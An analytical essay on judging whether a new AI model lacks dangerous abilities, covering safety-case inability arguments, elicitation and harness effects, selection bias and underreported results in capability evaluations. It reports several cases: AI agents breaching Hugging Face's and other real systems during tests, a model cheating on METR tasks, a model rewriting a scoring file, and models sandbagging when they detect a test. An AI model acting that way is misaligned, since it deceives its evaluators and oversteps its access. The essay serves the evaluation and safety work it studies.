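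OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating both models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage.

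This trigger depends on what people are about to do with the model, not on how it compares with an earlier one. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for it, because the harm happened while the company was still testing, and a comparison just before release would have come too late. Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

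A comparison can also support caution. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, starts from three models that their developers had decided might have reached a dangerous level in biology. Any model with similar scores on biology tests counts as dangerous too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, shows otherwise. This approach also relies on the tests tracking the danger, but a mistake here would mostly cause expense and inconvenience.

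### How much one general score can predict

Comparing a new model with models already tested works best if AI models differ mainly in overall capability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize as a general factor. If a similar factor explained nearly all the differences between models, a few general tests would be enough to rank them on dangerous tasks. The Frontier Model Forum relies on a correlation of this kind when it recommends tests of mathematics, science and problem-solving, but it gives no figure for its strength.

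The size of the correlation matters a great deal. Suppose general scores and skill at some dangerous task both follow a bell curve across models, and we know the correlation between them. We can then calculate how often a model with a lower general score than another is better at the dangerous task, given the gap between their general scores. We express that gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely models' scores typically spread.

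| Gap in general score | Correlation of 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 36% | 23% | 14% |
| One standard deviation | 24% | 7% | 1.6% |
| Two standard deviations | 8% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

Even a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would consider very high, leaves a 23% chance that a slightly weaker model is better at the dangerous task. That is much too high to ignore if the reference model was close to being dangerous. With a gap of two standard deviations, the same correlation makes a reversal very unlikely. Evaluators can therefore use general scores to clear a model that is much weaker than its reference, but the scores are weak evidence about one that is nearly as strong.

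A published correlation may also be higher than the correlation among the models a developer wants to compare. Studies that include both tiny and enormous models will find a strong general factor, because the enormous ones are better at almost everything. Developers usually compare models that are much more similar. A correlation of 0.95 across a wide range of models falls to about 0.71 among models whose general scores vary only a third as much, assuming task-specific differences stay the same size.

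### Models with uneven abilities

AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case of uneven ability. It could not have answered a single question on a general knowledge test, but that would not have shown it was bad at Go. Language models are more like one another than like AlphaGo Zero, though their abilities still need not rise together. In one of the persuasion studies mentioned earlier, the number of facts in a model's replies affected its persuasiveness more than the model's size did.

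Developers also make models uneven on purpose. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI made available in November 2026 only to a few customers it had screened, specializes in finding weaknesses in software and attacking them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company gave it a cybersecurity rating of Critical, one level above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. These ratings do not measure how either model would do on general tests, but a developer that trains a model for one dangerous field should expect general scores to understate the model's abilities in that field.

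A single measure of intelligence is especially likely to miss this. In late 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that OpenAI regarded perplexity as the closest thing to an "IQ" for a model, to be used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

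Suppose one word in 10,000 of the test text concerns a dangerous subject, and a new model halves its perplexity on that subject. Its overall perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.9994. If it became even slightly worse at predicting everything else, it would look like the less capable model overall. Measuring perplexity separately on text about the dangerous subject, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for scientific and technical fields, would reveal the change.

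Averages of test scores can hide a danger in the same way. Here are two invented models, with scores out of 100:

| Test | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 60 |
| Biology | 60 | 50 |
| Breaking into networks | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Suppose specialists believe that a model becomes dangerous when it scores above 50 on breaking into networks, and a new model scores higher on that test than a model already tested, though their average scores across all tests are equal. A developer who compared only the averages would clear the new model, but one who required every score to be no higher than the older model's, as the EU's Code does, would notice the difference and investigate.

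But if the developer had left that test out, the new model would have scored ten points lower on each of the other three and passed even the strict rule. Adding more tests of other subjects would not help. The comparison is only as good as its tests for the particular danger, and somebody has to think of that danger before they can choose a test for it.

Comparing models one at a time can also miss what they can do together. The Forum warns of this in a different kind of assessment, but the warning applies here too. If the reference model plans attacks well but writes poor code, and the new model has the opposite strengths, neither may be able to break into the network alone. An attacker with access to both could use one to plan and the other to write the code.

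The developer's shortcut is reasonable if the 41st model is a smaller version of the 40th, with similar training, no new abilities, and much lower scores on tests that include computer security. If the developer gave it extra training on security flaws, or if its scores are only a point or two lower, someone should test it on the network.

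## The view that only tests of the system itself can settle the matter

The most demanding of the four views would have every model attempt the dangerous task, or something close to it, including models that look weaker than their predecessors. People who hold this view don't think the failures of 40 other models, or a low score on a general exam, can show what the 41st will do. They also want a reason to believe that a model that fails in the test would fail outside it.

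*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a safety case for an AI system has to contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The paper describes four ways to argue that an AI system is safe, and compares them to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

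A developer who claims that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe has to imagine it running without restrictions, on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and show that it still couldn't cause one.

### From a threat to a test

In the version that Clymer and colleagues give, the developer has to establish six things:

1. Specialists acting as attackers have listed the ways in which people could use the system, or the system could act by itself, to cause the harm.
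2. They have designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the plans on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns from its users or someone modifies it.
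6. The specialists are about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

Only the third of these is a test result. The other five are reasons to think the result means what the developer says it does, and most of the disagreement is about those reasons.

A proxy task can be much easier than the dangerous task it represents. Clymer and colleagues consider a plan in which an AI system earns money and copies itself across the internet. Their proxy task is to open an account, without help, on a website that pays people for small jobs. A system that can't open the account presumably can't carry out the plan. But plenty of harmless systems could open it, so a pass doesn't show that the system is dangerous. If a system passes, the developer can no longer use this proxy as evidence that the system can't carry out the plan, and needs a harder one.

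Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out how the argument applies to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them were at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. They describe each threat by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They then ask whether the model would raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

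Their proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To interpret a score, testers also need to know how well people do without the model. In an invented example, non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the exercises, apprentices solve 40%, and non-experts with the model solve 15%. The model helps non-experts a little, but they still do much worse than apprentices. Testers would also run the model as an agent, because a skilled attacker could build one that does better than a person chatting with the model.

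Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to the steps, which are specific reasons a step could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model does badly on. The list of threats might omit methods governments keep secret, and a hostile state might have better data for training the model than the testers do. Listing these problems doesn't solve them, but it lets critics dispute specific steps instead of a general claim that the model is safe.

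One proposed shortcut is to test for the easiest threats first, on the grounds that a model that can't help with an attack needing little skill probably can't help with one needing a lot. This is not fully reliable, since what is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. A model might be bad at guiding a beginner and still find flaws in code that experts have missed.

No proxy task can cover new kinds of attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. That may be sensible, but it is no longer an argument from inability, and a developer who has let everyone download the model can't do it.

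### Whether a failure can set an upper limit

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI object to the argument's fourth step. They agree that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but they deny that a failure shows it can't do more, because testers have no principled way of telling whether they have drawn out its best performance.

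In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited only 5% of a set of programs with a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then built a better harness around the same, unchanged model, and it exploited 71% of the programs on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a missing skill from what it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails separate tests of each part of a dangerous job might therefore still complete the whole job.

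Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it can do. Testers may also have advantages over the attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training. The exception no longer holds if a thief copies the model or the attacker is a state with better experts, and Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of the time fell well short of the standard anyway. They see no similar exception for a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester knew how to bring out. Models may also underperform when they detect a test.

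Clymer and colleagues argued in their earlier report that a large enough margin of safety can make up for imperfect testing. They mention GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Nobody has tried every possible prompt on it, yet it would be odd to worry that one of them could make it bring down a power grid. GPT-2 fails at vastly easier tasks, and no known technique improves a model by nearly enough.

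I think both sides are right about something here, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure does not by itself set an upper limit on what a system can do. The argument from a margin of safety adds the premise that better elicitation could improve results only so much, and the evidence for that premise comes from other models. So even someone who insists on testing the system itself needs a reference class of past gains from better elicitation.

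The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* recommends the approach for systems with low enough capabilities, and warns that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Clymer and colleagues think it could be strong evidence about weak systems but doubt that it will work for powerful ones, because a system that could do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

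### What one failed attempt shows

Suppose the 41st model has now been tried on the test network and has failed to break in. Whether this shows that it can't break in depends partly on what "can" means. On the philosophical account mentioned earlier, a model can do a task if there is at least one set of conditions, including the prompt and the harness, under which it would reliably succeed if it tried.

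A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if that is the best explanation of its output, even if it has no wish or intention to do the task. Testers can check this by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but this is no evidence that it can add, since it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

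The same check applies to failures. Testers could move the flaw to a different machine on the network, which should change what the model does if it is trying to break in. They could then rename the machines, which shouldn't matter much. A model that gives the same general advice about passwords every time was not attempting the task, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could do it.

The record of a failed run might show any of the following:

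| What the model did | Was it trying to break in? | What the testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | No | Test a version without the safety training |
| Changed the scoring file to report a success | No, it was trying to get a good score | Discard the run as evidence about break-ins, but investigate the cheating |
| Found the flaw, then lost its notes when the harness deleted them | Yes, in poor conditions | Fix the harness and repeat the test |
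| Tried every plausible method and ran out of ideas with time to spare | Yes, in good conditions | Count the run as evidence of inability |

Even the last row covers only one set of conditions. A model has the ability if it succeeds under any set, so saying that it lacks the ability means saying that it fails under every set, and nobody can test them all. This is Barnett and Thiergart's objection in another form. A developer can make the claim more manageable by limiting it to conditions that a realistic attacker could arrange. The limited claim is narrower than "the model can't", but closer to what the developer needs to know before a release.

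A model that always refuses a task might still succeed if it tried. If so, it has the ability on this account, and its developer can't argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer would need to show that nobody can get around the refusals, which is an argument from trustworthiness.

Extra training is a borderline case because a retrained model is technically a different model. But if a small amount of training is enough, the model probably had most of the ability already, and an attacker won't care about the difference. Clymer and colleagues regard training on worked human examples as the best available check. If a model still fails after seeing how people do the task, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task the way they do. Failure after training that rewards success is weaker evidence, because the model may never have succeeded and so had nothing to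 learn from.

Training on examples can also mislead. The examples may be too few or too similar, or they may use a method that suits people but not the model. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has invented.

### One model with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so 62.7% is not the share of games it won.

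ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. In Astra's case, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
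|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Surprisingly, low effort with the Standard harness produced a worse score than no reasoning. A tester who had tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a model that could reach nearly 100%.

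According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the Adapter shows how well a model does with the support its developer built for it. An inability argument needs the second kind of result, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse harness. The two are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

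OpenAI had already found a similar effect in Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining.

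OpenAI ran this test and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. In one of the games, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. Anyone who had taken those failures as proof of what current models couldn't do would have been wrong about a model that already existed.

The usual gain is probably smaller than in these cases. People are much more likely to publicize a setting that triples a score than one that has no effect, and METR found only a modest difference when it ran o3 on two testing systems. Keeping a model's reasoning may also help more in a long game than in a short exam. But a safety margin has to cover unusually large gains, because an attacker needs to find only one setting that produces them.

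### When the testers can't agree on what counts

METR had a different problem when it tested Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated on a number of tasks, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
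| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given here |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

On the conditional account of ability, discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated seems right. If Sol was trying to get a passing score some other way, those attempts don't show whether it could do the tasks. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure gives a neater number, but it assumes that Sol couldn't do a task because it didn't.

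The right rule for scoring cheating also depends on the danger being assessed. Sol should not get credit for tampering with a test of whether it can write a large program, but someone who wants to know whether it can get into places where it shouldn't be might learn more from the tampering than from the task.

Although METR could test the model itself, it also had to use other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Direct testing was supposed to replace such comparisons and past records.

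### How wide the margin has to be

In the invented cyber test, non-experts with the model solved 15% of the exercises, well below the apprentices' 40%. But a low score on one set of tasks can be a poor measure of how far a model is from being dangerous, as GPT-4 Turbo showed when it went from 5% to 71%. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on its separate parts. A model that fails even the easy versions is further from danger than one that passes them all and fails only the full task.

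When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 with respect to automating AI research and copying itself beyond human control. That judgment relied partly on METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5, not only on tests of the new model.

Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 100 hours. Even at the top of METR's interval for Codex-Max, better elicitation would have to multiply the model's horizon by about 17 to give it a 50% chance of finishing the project. For Sol, the required factor is about nine at the standard estimate and only 2.5 at the top of the interval. If cheating counts as success, no increase is needed. These factors somewhat overstate the safety margin, because a much smaller chance of success than 50% might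 be enough to worry about.

The necessary margin also depends on what the developer can do after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for better harnesses and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. If anyone can download the model, today's test has to allow for every improvement people make in the coming years.

Developers have already stopped claiming that their models lack some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two smaller models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards against those risks. It places the models below the High threshold only in the third category, AI self-improvement. An argument from inability could still apply there, but the case for releasing the models now rests on safeguards for the other two categories.

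### A trial with people in a laboratory

A test of the model alone can also miss what matters, because many feared harms involve a person using it. Models have outscored experts on written tests about planning and correcting laboratory work, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may spoil the experiment anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of hands-on biology tasks, using either language models or the internet without them.

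The trial was unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered their design in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. Most of the few earlier studies of this kind had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those without. This null result is weak evidence against an effect, because the percentages correspond to only about four people with AI and five without. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% interval for the effect of AI that runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time.

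The individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval was wide and included the possibility of no gain. If that effect were real and applied independently to three tasks in a row, AI would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely, which the main result doesn't rule out.

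The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show that the models lacked the knowledge, since the participants may not have drawn it out, and it provides no direct evidence about people with some training. The result also does not automatically apply to GPT-5.6 or Astra, which came out about a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a new trial would need either about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, or a main task that more beginners can finish.

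## Whether the earlier failures are a fair sample

All four answers depend to some extent on a record of earlier models, because even people who insist on testing the 41st model directly rely partly on evidence about others. The calculations from 40 failures assumed that this record was a fair sample. But people chose which models to test, which tasks to give them and which results to publish. Any of these choices can change what we can infer from the failures, even if the testers got each model's best performance.

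### Two ways to collect 40 failures

In category sampling, a tester takes members of a class and checks whether they have some property. In property sampling, she takes cases that have the property and checks which class they belong to. Both methods can produce the same list of 40 failures. A tester might have picked 40 models and watched them all fail, or a critic might have searched the internet for failures and stopped at 40.

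Suppose we think it equally likely that 1% or 10% of models can do the task. If the tester picked her models without knowing how they would do, the chance of 40 failures was 67% if the true share is 1%, and 1.5% if it is 10%. Her result therefore moves the odds from even to about 45 to 1 in favour of 1%. The critic's list leaves the odds even, because he was certain to end up with 40 failures in either case.

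His list can show which kinds of model fail, so even a list made up entirely of failures can be good evidence that some models succeed. Suppose the first ten failures he finds all come from small models, although small and large models are equally common and people have tried both equally often. If both sizes failed at the same rate, this would happen once in 1,024 searches. If only small models fail, it would happen every time. Someone who initially gave these two possibilities even odds should now be 99.9% sure that only small models fail.

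Both calculations give the probability of the observed cases among those that could have reached us. *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) describes the selection with a function S(d), which is 1 if someone could have observed case d and 0 if the selection hides it. The paper treats what we see as a random draw from the cases where S is 1. The probability of an observed case under a hypothesis is therefore its ordinary probability divided by the total probability of all cases where S is 1. If 10% of models can do the task, a failure has an ordinary probability of 0.9. The tester would have recorded successes too, so for her failures we divide by 1 and get 0.9. The critic would have kept only failures, so for his we divide by 0.9 and get 1.

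### Whether people notice the difference

Hayes and colleagues built on an experiment by Lawson and Kalish (2009), who showed people a sample of small birds that all had the same made-up property. Some participants heard a cover story implying category sampling, and others heard one implying property sampling. The property sampling group was less willing to believe that other animals had the property. Theories based on similarity alone can't explain this, because both groups saw the same birds.

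In their first experiment, Hayes and colleagues asked 100 students to imagine that they were scientists on an unexplored island. Each student saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". The researchers told half of the students that the expedition had only had time to collect small birds, and the other half that it had collected only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium. The students then estimated how many out of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium.

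Students in the screening group gave lower estimates than the other group. The data were about 14 times as probable if the sampling story affected the estimates as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of about 14). The screening group's reasoning makes sense, because a screening test would have let through an owl with plaxium, and none turned up. The other group couldn't draw the same inference, because they knew that the expedition had ignored owls.

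Some students in each group also saw five other animals without plaxium. Seeing these animals greatly lowered the estimates of students who thought the expedition had collected only small birds, but had no clear effect on the screening group, who had presumably already concluded that other animals lacked plaxium.

The second experiment, with 225 online participants, was set on an imaginary planet. A robot collected small rocks containing plaxium, either because its claw was too small for anything else or because a special camera had detected the plaxium. After two rocks, the groups' ratings of how likely other rocks were to contain plaxium did not clearly differ. After six they did, and after twelve the evidence for a difference was stronger. This is also sensible, since two small rocks in a row could easily be chance.

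People did worse when they had to consider how common each kind of rock was. If large rocks are rare, the camera would seldom find one even if they all contained plaxium, so their absence means little. In the third experiment, with 789 participants, the researchers said that one size was about six times as common as the other. They found no clear sign that participants used this to explain the missing large rocks, and three similar experiments gave essentially the same result. In the fourth experiment, they raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a screen that illustrated it. When large rocks were rare, the sampling story then made no clear difference to ratings of the largest rocks.

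Hayes and colleagues compared people's answers with a Bayesian model's. The correlation was 0.84 in the third experiment and above 0.9 in three others. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because people in every experiment were less willing to generalize to less similar items, which any sensible model would predict. But the Bayesian model also reproduced most of the effects of the sampling stories.

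In one departure from people's judgments, the model accounted for small birds without plaxium that the screening test had filtered out, while people seemed less likely to consider them. Someone who reads a list of failed AI systems makes the same mistake if they forget about similar systems that succeeded and so never made the list.

Two other studies suggest that people consider how evidence was chosen when they generalize from it. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) found that even infants do this. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) found that people's tendency to generalize more from varied examples than from similar ones depends on believing that the examples were chosen to be helpful. A varied list of AI failures may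 therefore seem more convincing than it should if readers wrongly assume that its compiler chose the examples to inform them.

In the rock experiments, participants had to pass a short quiz on how the robot chose its rocks before they could continue. People who read about AI failures are rarely told so clearly how those failures were chosen.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some tests are made up of questions selected because existing models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, generally excluded candidate questions that leading language models answered correctly in trials. This was reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show which is best. But early models scored low partly because of how the questions were chosen.

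Suppose a model always answers 400 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, gets 300 right half the time, and never gets the other 300 right. It would score about 55% on the full set. The test's makers try each question on the model once and keep the ones it gets wrong, which leaves about 450. The model's score on those is 0%, but if it tried them again, it would get about 75 right, or 17%, without having improved.

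Suppose a second model would also score 55% on the full set, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. It would score about 55% on the 450 questions too, so the public would see a jump from 0% to 55% between two equally capable models. The real jump would probably be smaller, because models tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

Keeping only the questions that every model used in the screening failed makes those models look weaker in the subject than they are, and makes the next models' improvement look larger. The selection guarantees those failures, so they give little reason to expect a new model to fail.

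To correct for this, readers need to know which models the makers used for screening, how many questions they discarded, and how those models would score on a random sample of all the candidate questions. If the makers don't publish this, readers can at least consider only the results of models that weren't used to choose the questions.

The same correction applies to the 41st model. Suppose the testers chose their network because the first ten models couldn't break into it. Even if 30% of models could break into any given network, ten models in a row would fail on about 28 of every 1,000 candidate networks, so someone looking for such a network could easily find one. A cautious reader would therefore count only the 30 failures that came after the choice. That raises the 95% upper bound on the share of capable models from 7.2% to 9.5%, a fairly small change because most of the failures came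 later. If the testers had chosen the network after all 40 failures, the reader would have no failures left to count.

### Models missing from the public record

In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached OpenAI's Critical level of cybersecurity ability. Anyone who judged what AI could do from released models alone would have left out the most important case.

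Hayes and colleagues note that S could also be between 0 and 1, if the selection hides only some of the cases. Suppose developers have finished 100 models, 20 of which can do a dangerous task. They release all 80 that can't do it, but only two of the 20 that can, so S is 1 for the incapable models and 0.1 for the capable ones. Of the 82 public models, 2.4% can do the task, compared with 20% of all 100. A tester who tries 40 of the public models at random will see only failures about one time in four. If she could choose 40 from all 100, she would almost never see that.

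The 2.4% figure is right for someone who picks a public model at random, but far too low for a developer that has just finished the 41st model and hasn't decided whether to release it. Other developers withheld most of the capable models from the public record, and the new model hasn't yet been through that selection. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, it should start from 20%. Using the public record to justify the release would be circular, since the record looks reassuring partly because developers withheld capable models.

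Developers sometimes shelve a model because it is disappointing, which hides failures from the public record. For dangerous abilities, however, the larger risk is probably that failure looks more universal than it is, because those abilities are a reason to delay or restrict a release. Even if every model eventually comes out, the public record will be some months behind what developers have built.

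A list of the models each developer has trained, with dates and the reasons for holding any back, would show how much is missing from the record. Results from outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would fill much of the gap. Anthropic's published analyses of riskier internal models could also help, though the company decides which models need one. A developer can include its own unreleased models in the record, but it usually can't test its competitors'.

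### Failures and successes that nobody reports

In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described a strong bias against reporting negative results. A person or company that tries an AI tool on an open problem and makes no real progress has little reason to announce it. If they do, the news is less likely to spread than news of a success.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The database showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%. At that rate, ten widely shared solutions would represent 500 to 1,000 attempts.

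The rate isn't the chance of solving any particular problem. According to The Decoder, Tao has pointed out that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never received serious study. The number of human attempts is therefore unknown too. Many mathematicians may have tried and failed to solve a problem that has been open for 50 years, or almost nobody may have tried.

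Unreported failures make AI look better at mathematics than it is. But if people are eager to announce successes, hearing of none is stronger evidence that there were none. Suppose we start with an even chance that some model has already done a particular task. If 95% of such successes would become public, as might be true for a famous mathematical problem, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If only 20% would, as might be true for a break-in by criminals or a government, hearing nothing lowers it only to 44%. To judge how strong that evidence is, we need some idea of who has tried the task and whether they would tell anyone if it worked.

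A fixed set of tasks removes much of the problem, as long as the testers publish every result. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) reports results for seven models on the same 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences, so the denominator is clear. The number of successes, however, depends on the grader. Four AI graders judged that Astra had solved between 9 and 15 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol between 5 and 7. OpenAI's grader gave both OpenAI models their highest counts and the other five models their lowest. It may have favoured OpenAI's models, or it may have been better at finding mistakes in the others' work.

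### Zero out of how many?

Developers' safety reports have a similar problem. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, audited how eight AI developers reported zero or near-zero results between January 2025 and August 2026. For three of them, the claim he selected included a count:

| Model | Reported successes | What counts as one trial | 95% upper bound |
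|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run at a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One challenge, with up to 30 attempts to solve it | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One challenge, with between 5 and 30 attempts to solve it | 21% |

The last column, which isn't from Singh, applies the exact formula for a run of failures to each count, assuming that the trials are independent. For o3-mini, it bounds the success rate at one task. For the other two, it bounds the share of similar challenges that the model could solve in the attempts allowed. Singh warns against treating counts of tasks and counts of attempts as interchangeable. We can learn a lot about four challenges from thirty failed attempts at each, but little about a fifth.

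The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI didn't give the number of trials, and he found no suitable document from Mistral AI. Microsoft reported a self-harm defect rate of 0% for its Phi-4-Mini model. Singh notes that the company may have rounded a figure like this, so the number of defects may not have been zero. The figure could mean no defects in 20 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, or four defects in 1,000 trials, which would show that the model sometimes fails.

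A missing denominator probably makes a record of failure look stronger than it is, since a reader can easily assume that the testers tried many times. To correct this, developers should report how many tasks they tested, how many attempts they made at each and how many succeeded. Singh's audit can't show how often developers omit this information, because he selected one claim per developer, giving priority to the earliest suitable document with a count. A developer that left out the denominator there may have given it elsewhere.

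A reported count can still mislead if the testers ran other trials and left them out. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. If its developer runs three batches of ten, the chance that at least one batch has no successes is about 72%. The developer could then publish only that batch and truthfully report 0 out of 10.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines a similar gap in model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. Many explain how to repeat the training, often down to the settings for its random choices, but don't report how often repeat runs fail. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes that developers count failures against a standard they state in advance, follow a fixed procedure and publish a log of their runs. This makes it harder to hide a bad run, but outsiders still can't confirm that the log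 is complete.

Readers can sometimes check the reported rate by repeating the work. For a test of a dangerous ability, that means giving the same model the same task again, which outsiders can't do unless the developer has given them access to the model.

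## Whether the newest model is a typical member of its class

The sample of 40 models is as fair as it can be if the testers left none out and published every result, but the 41st model is still newer than all of them. Laplace's formula ignores this because it uses only the number of successes and failures, not their order.

The formula ignores the order of failures and successes. If 20 models fail and the next 20 succeed, it gives the 41st a 50% chance of success, the same as if the 40 results had alternated. That estimate is reasonable for the alternating record but implausible after 20 successes in a row.

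The formula works only for exchangeable cases, meaning cases whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. A series of improving models does not meet this condition.

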